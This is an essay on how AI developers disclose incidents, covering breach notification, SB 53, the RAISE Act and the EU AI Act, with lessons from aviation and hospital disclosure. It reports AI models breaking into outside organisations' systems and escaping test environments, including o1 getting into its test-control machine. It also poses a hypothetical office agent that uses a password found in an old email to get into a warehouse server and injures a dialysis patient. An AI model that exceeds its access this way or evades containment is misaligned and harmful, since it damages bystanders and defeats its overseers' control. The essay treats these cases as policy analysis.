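The first people to tell are those who can still limit the damage. American breach notification laws reduced identity theft only modestly, but an organisation that learns of a break-in can change its passwords the same day. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

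Notifying bystanders is harder than notifying customers because the developer doesn't have bystanders' contact details. It may have to reach them through the organisation whose system the model entered, or make a public announcement before it knows who was affected.

Regulators come next, and their rules differ considerably. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

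| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public learns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | In force |
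| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Annual reports from a new state office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | No automatic publication | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
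| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same kinds of harm | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive cases | No automatic publication | The EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone most high-risk rules until December 2027 or later |

Which incidents companies must report matters more than how quickly they must report them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the Hugging Face break-in met SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definitions suggest this was because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the category for deceptive models excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. The European code is broader and requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, so a similar break-in might count there. Anthropic, Google and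 OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta refused.

Pressure to lower California's threshold has come from several sources. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law after the break-in. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, recommends that the government receive enough information about serious incidents. The governor's November recommendations also include wider incident reporting.

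California exempts individual incident reports from public records requests. This makes it safer for companies to be candid, but a confidential report can't build public trust or prepare people for the next incident. A company that wants public credit for disclosing an incident still has to announce it itself.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where members of the public, as well as developers, can confidentially report critical safety incidents. A company whose AI has hurt somebody therefore can't count on being the first to tell the state.

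How soon a company should tell everyone else depends on how much it knows. Equifax's six-week delay looked secretive, while Anthropic's quick account in July turned out to be wrong. A short first notice can avoid both problems if it separates what the company has confirmed from what it is still checking. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more. The forewarning experiment on changing health advice suggests that telling people in advance that the account could change may help protect trust.

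### Why companies and their staff stay silent

If a safety engineer writes that a model might escape from its test environment, a lawyer may later use that document as evidence before a jury. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November 2026. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the attorney general accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk.

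The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions, removed their safeguards for testing, and for weeks missed signs that the models had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations, but OpenAI's own system cards could help the state prove what the company knew.

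The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The evidence from Tesla and SolarWinds suggests that such assurances are more dangerous for a company than warnings. A cautious lawyer might advise publishing neither, but silence would not have kept OpenAI's records private. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the attorney general had already served a subpoena in October for more details about the security and risks of OpenAI's models.

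People also fear blame for warnings that turn out to be unnecessary. Caviola and colleagues asked 397 Americans to imagine being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Half would have to give the warning publicly under their own names, and the other half could give it anonymously.

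| Average on a seven-point scale | Public warning | Anonymous warning |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of warning | 4.56 | 5.25 |
| Concern about blame | 4.12 | 2.90 |

The researchers had assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, so a belief that nobody would listen does not explain why people in the public group held back. In another of the studies, 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely but milder one, although they were told to treat both as equally important to prepare for. Their fears seem justified, because Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, consider a warning less justified if the harm never happens.

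The participants were imagining their own reputations, and a company with a legal department may weigh the risks differently. Still, an employee who considers reporting an unlikely danger faces ridicule if it never happens and may have to testify if it does. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing such dangers from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections address the fear that the virus experiment measured.

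Developers seldom volunteer much after an incident either. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from a company responsible for the AI. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues judged only five to be official responses that a company had volunteered. Most of the others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or politicians, or quoted a company's answers to journalists.

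In those answers, companies often blamed somebody else. When a system for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it. After *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher said a supplier had promised that humans wrote them. Even in official responses, companies said they wanted to learn but didn't explain what they had learned or would change.

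A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused users in 2016, but in a case where it had harmed another organisation, it opened an investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individuals, which would put bystanders at a disadvantage. However, the comparison rests on very few cases, and the data predate the long accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

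### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has made it less risky to admit mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

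The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and in 1976 it had NASA take over running it. Pilots could then describe their mistakes to an agency that had no power to suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes reports. The FAA agrees not to use the reports against the people who file them, and usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within 10 days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than two million reports.

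AI companies could share near misses in a similar way. When OpenAI's o1 model broke into the machine that controlled its test in 2024, nobody was harmed, but other companies could have used the episode to check their own test environments. SB 53 only partly provides for this. It keeps incident reports confidential, but it doesn't protect developers who report from penalties, and its definition of an incident leaves out most near misses.

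The comparison has limits. Pilots usually die in the crashes they fail to prevent, so they have a strong reason to report dangers. An AI engineer rarely shares the risk with the people a model might harm. The system also protects individuals who make honest mistakes, and giving the same protection to a company that rushed its testing could let it hide a pattern of carelessness from the public.

Reports also help only if somebody acts on them. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, a captain used NASA's reporting system to complain that the plane's flight manual was inadequate. Most people heard about the complaint only when newspapers found it after the second crash.

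### Disclosure and compensation in hospitals

Hospitals offer a closer parallel for cases where an injured person wants an explanation. For decades many lawyers advised doctors to admit nothing after a mistake. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began doing the opposite. Its staff investigate when a patient is harmed, tell the patient what they find, and apologise and offer compensation if the care was unreasonable. If they think the care was reasonable, they explain why and defend it in court if necessary.

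In 2010 Allen Kachalia and colleagues used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare claims against the health system before and after it fully adopted this approach.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Liability costs also fell by about 60%. Many people had expected disclosure to attract more claims, because it tells patients about mistakes they might never have discovered. At the least, the Michigan figures show that disclosure need not lead to a large increase in lawsuits.

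The Michigan results don't show that candour caused the decline, because the study had no comparison group and malpractice claims may have been falling throughout the state. A later study in Massachusetts compared hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that had not. New claims and legal costs improved at some of the hospitals with the programme, and liability did not get worse at any of them. These results are weaker than Michigan's, but the comparison group makes them better evidence of the programme's effect.

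The Michigan approach combines disclosure with an investigation, an apology and money, so we can't tell how much each contributes. An AI company that copied only the apology could get a much less friendly response.

The approach is easier for hospitals in some ways. A hospital knows who its patients are, and Michigan law generally requires patients to give six months' notice before suing, which leaves time to investigate. An AI incident might harm thousands of strangers in several countries, with the model's developer, its customer and a software supplier disputing who should pay. For smaller incidents, the developer could still offer to pay first and recover the money from the others later, so that the injured person at least wouldn't have to work out who was at fault.

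### What to say about having foreseen the harm

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that does office work. A haulage firm asks the agent to reschedule deliveries, but a warehouse's booking system rejects the request. The agent finds a password in an old email and uses it to get into the warehouse's server, which also handles bookings for a patient transport service. The server crashes and stays down for six hours. A woman who needs dialysis misses her appointment and ends up in hospital.

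Before the release, the company might have made either of these statements:

- **General:** AI agents can behave unpredictably and could cause serious harm.
- **Specific:** In 3 of every 1,000 test tasks, the agent tried to use a password without permission. We added a filter, which stopped 999 of every 1,000 such attempts. Customers should also remove old passwords from any files the agent can read.

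The two statements leave the company with different answers after the crash.

| Question | After the general statement | After the specific statement |
|---|---|---|
| Did you know this could happen? | "We said AI could cause harm." | "Yes. We published how often it happened in our tests." |
| What did you do about it? | "We had a filter, and here are our internal records." | "We added the filter we described, and we had published its failure rate." |
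| Could anyone else have prevented it? | "We had not told customers about this problem." | "We had advised customers to remove old passwords." |

The first company may have run the same tests and installed the same filter, but if it says so now, people have to trust it or wait for an investigation. Its records would also prove that it knew about a specific danger and told customers only about a vague one, which puts it in much the same position as GM with its secret memo.

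The specific statement also lets outsiders check the company's claims. If customers give the agent a million tasks a year, it will attempt about 3,000 unauthorised logins, and about three will get past the filter. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is then 95%, so a single break-in is no evidence that the company misjudged the risk. If the company's figures were right, ten or more break-ins would happen in only about one year in 900, so people who saw that many could reasonably conclude that the filter was worse than the company had said.

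But by the same arithmetic, the company released a product knowing that it would almost certainly break into somebody's system within a year. Jurors who punished carmakers for weighing costs against deaths might find this just as offensive. The company's best answer would be evidence that, before the release, it had good reason to expect most break-ins to do little damage and had considered cheaper and safer designs.

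If an engineer had switched the filter off to make the agent faster, the specific statement would become the strongest evidence against the company. The general statement would still be true, but only because it contained no promises.

Neither statement would have reached the woman in hospital. The company can truthfully say that the haulage firm ignored its advice, and some blame may shift to the firm, as it did to the driver in the Tesla case. It could also truthfully tell her "we warned people about this", but she could not have done anything about the risk. The company would do better to tell her what it knew, what it did and how the filter failed, then offer to pay for her care. It should also avoid calling the crash unforeseeable, since its own test results would contradict that.

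No experiment has compared these answers. The confession studies offer the closest support. In them, explaining how the problem came to light increased trust, but the participants were students, not patients who had missed dialysis.

### Whether disclosure has to pay

One ethical objection to choosing warnings for their effect on blame is that people whom a technology might hurt are owed the truth about it, whether or not telling them helps the company. A surgeon has to tell a patient about the risk of nerve damage even if that makes a complaint more likely. Bystanders arguably have an even stronger claim to be told, because nobody asked them to accept the risk. Knowing about it at least lets them object, take precautions or vote for somebody who will regulate the technology.

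The objection seems right, but it doesn't tell companies exactly what to publish. Describing an unrepaired flaw in detail could help criminals exploit it. SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents for reasons such as security, as long as they describe the kind of information they removed and justify the removal where they safely can. A company also doesn't fulfil a duty to inform the public by putting a warning on page 140 of a system card.

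Telling people about a risk is also different from getting their consent. The cyclist who reads about the glare problem in a newspaper has not agreed to share the road with those cars, so the carmaker must still make them safe enough for people who would have refused. Companies that treat disclosure mainly as protection against blame are likely to overlook this.

If companies have a duty to disclose risks, evidence that disclosure sometimes increases blame is a reason to require it by law. Companies will readily publish warnings that protect them. Regulators need to focus on warnings that could increase blame, such as those about a specific danger to bystanders that the company knows about and has no good way to prevent.
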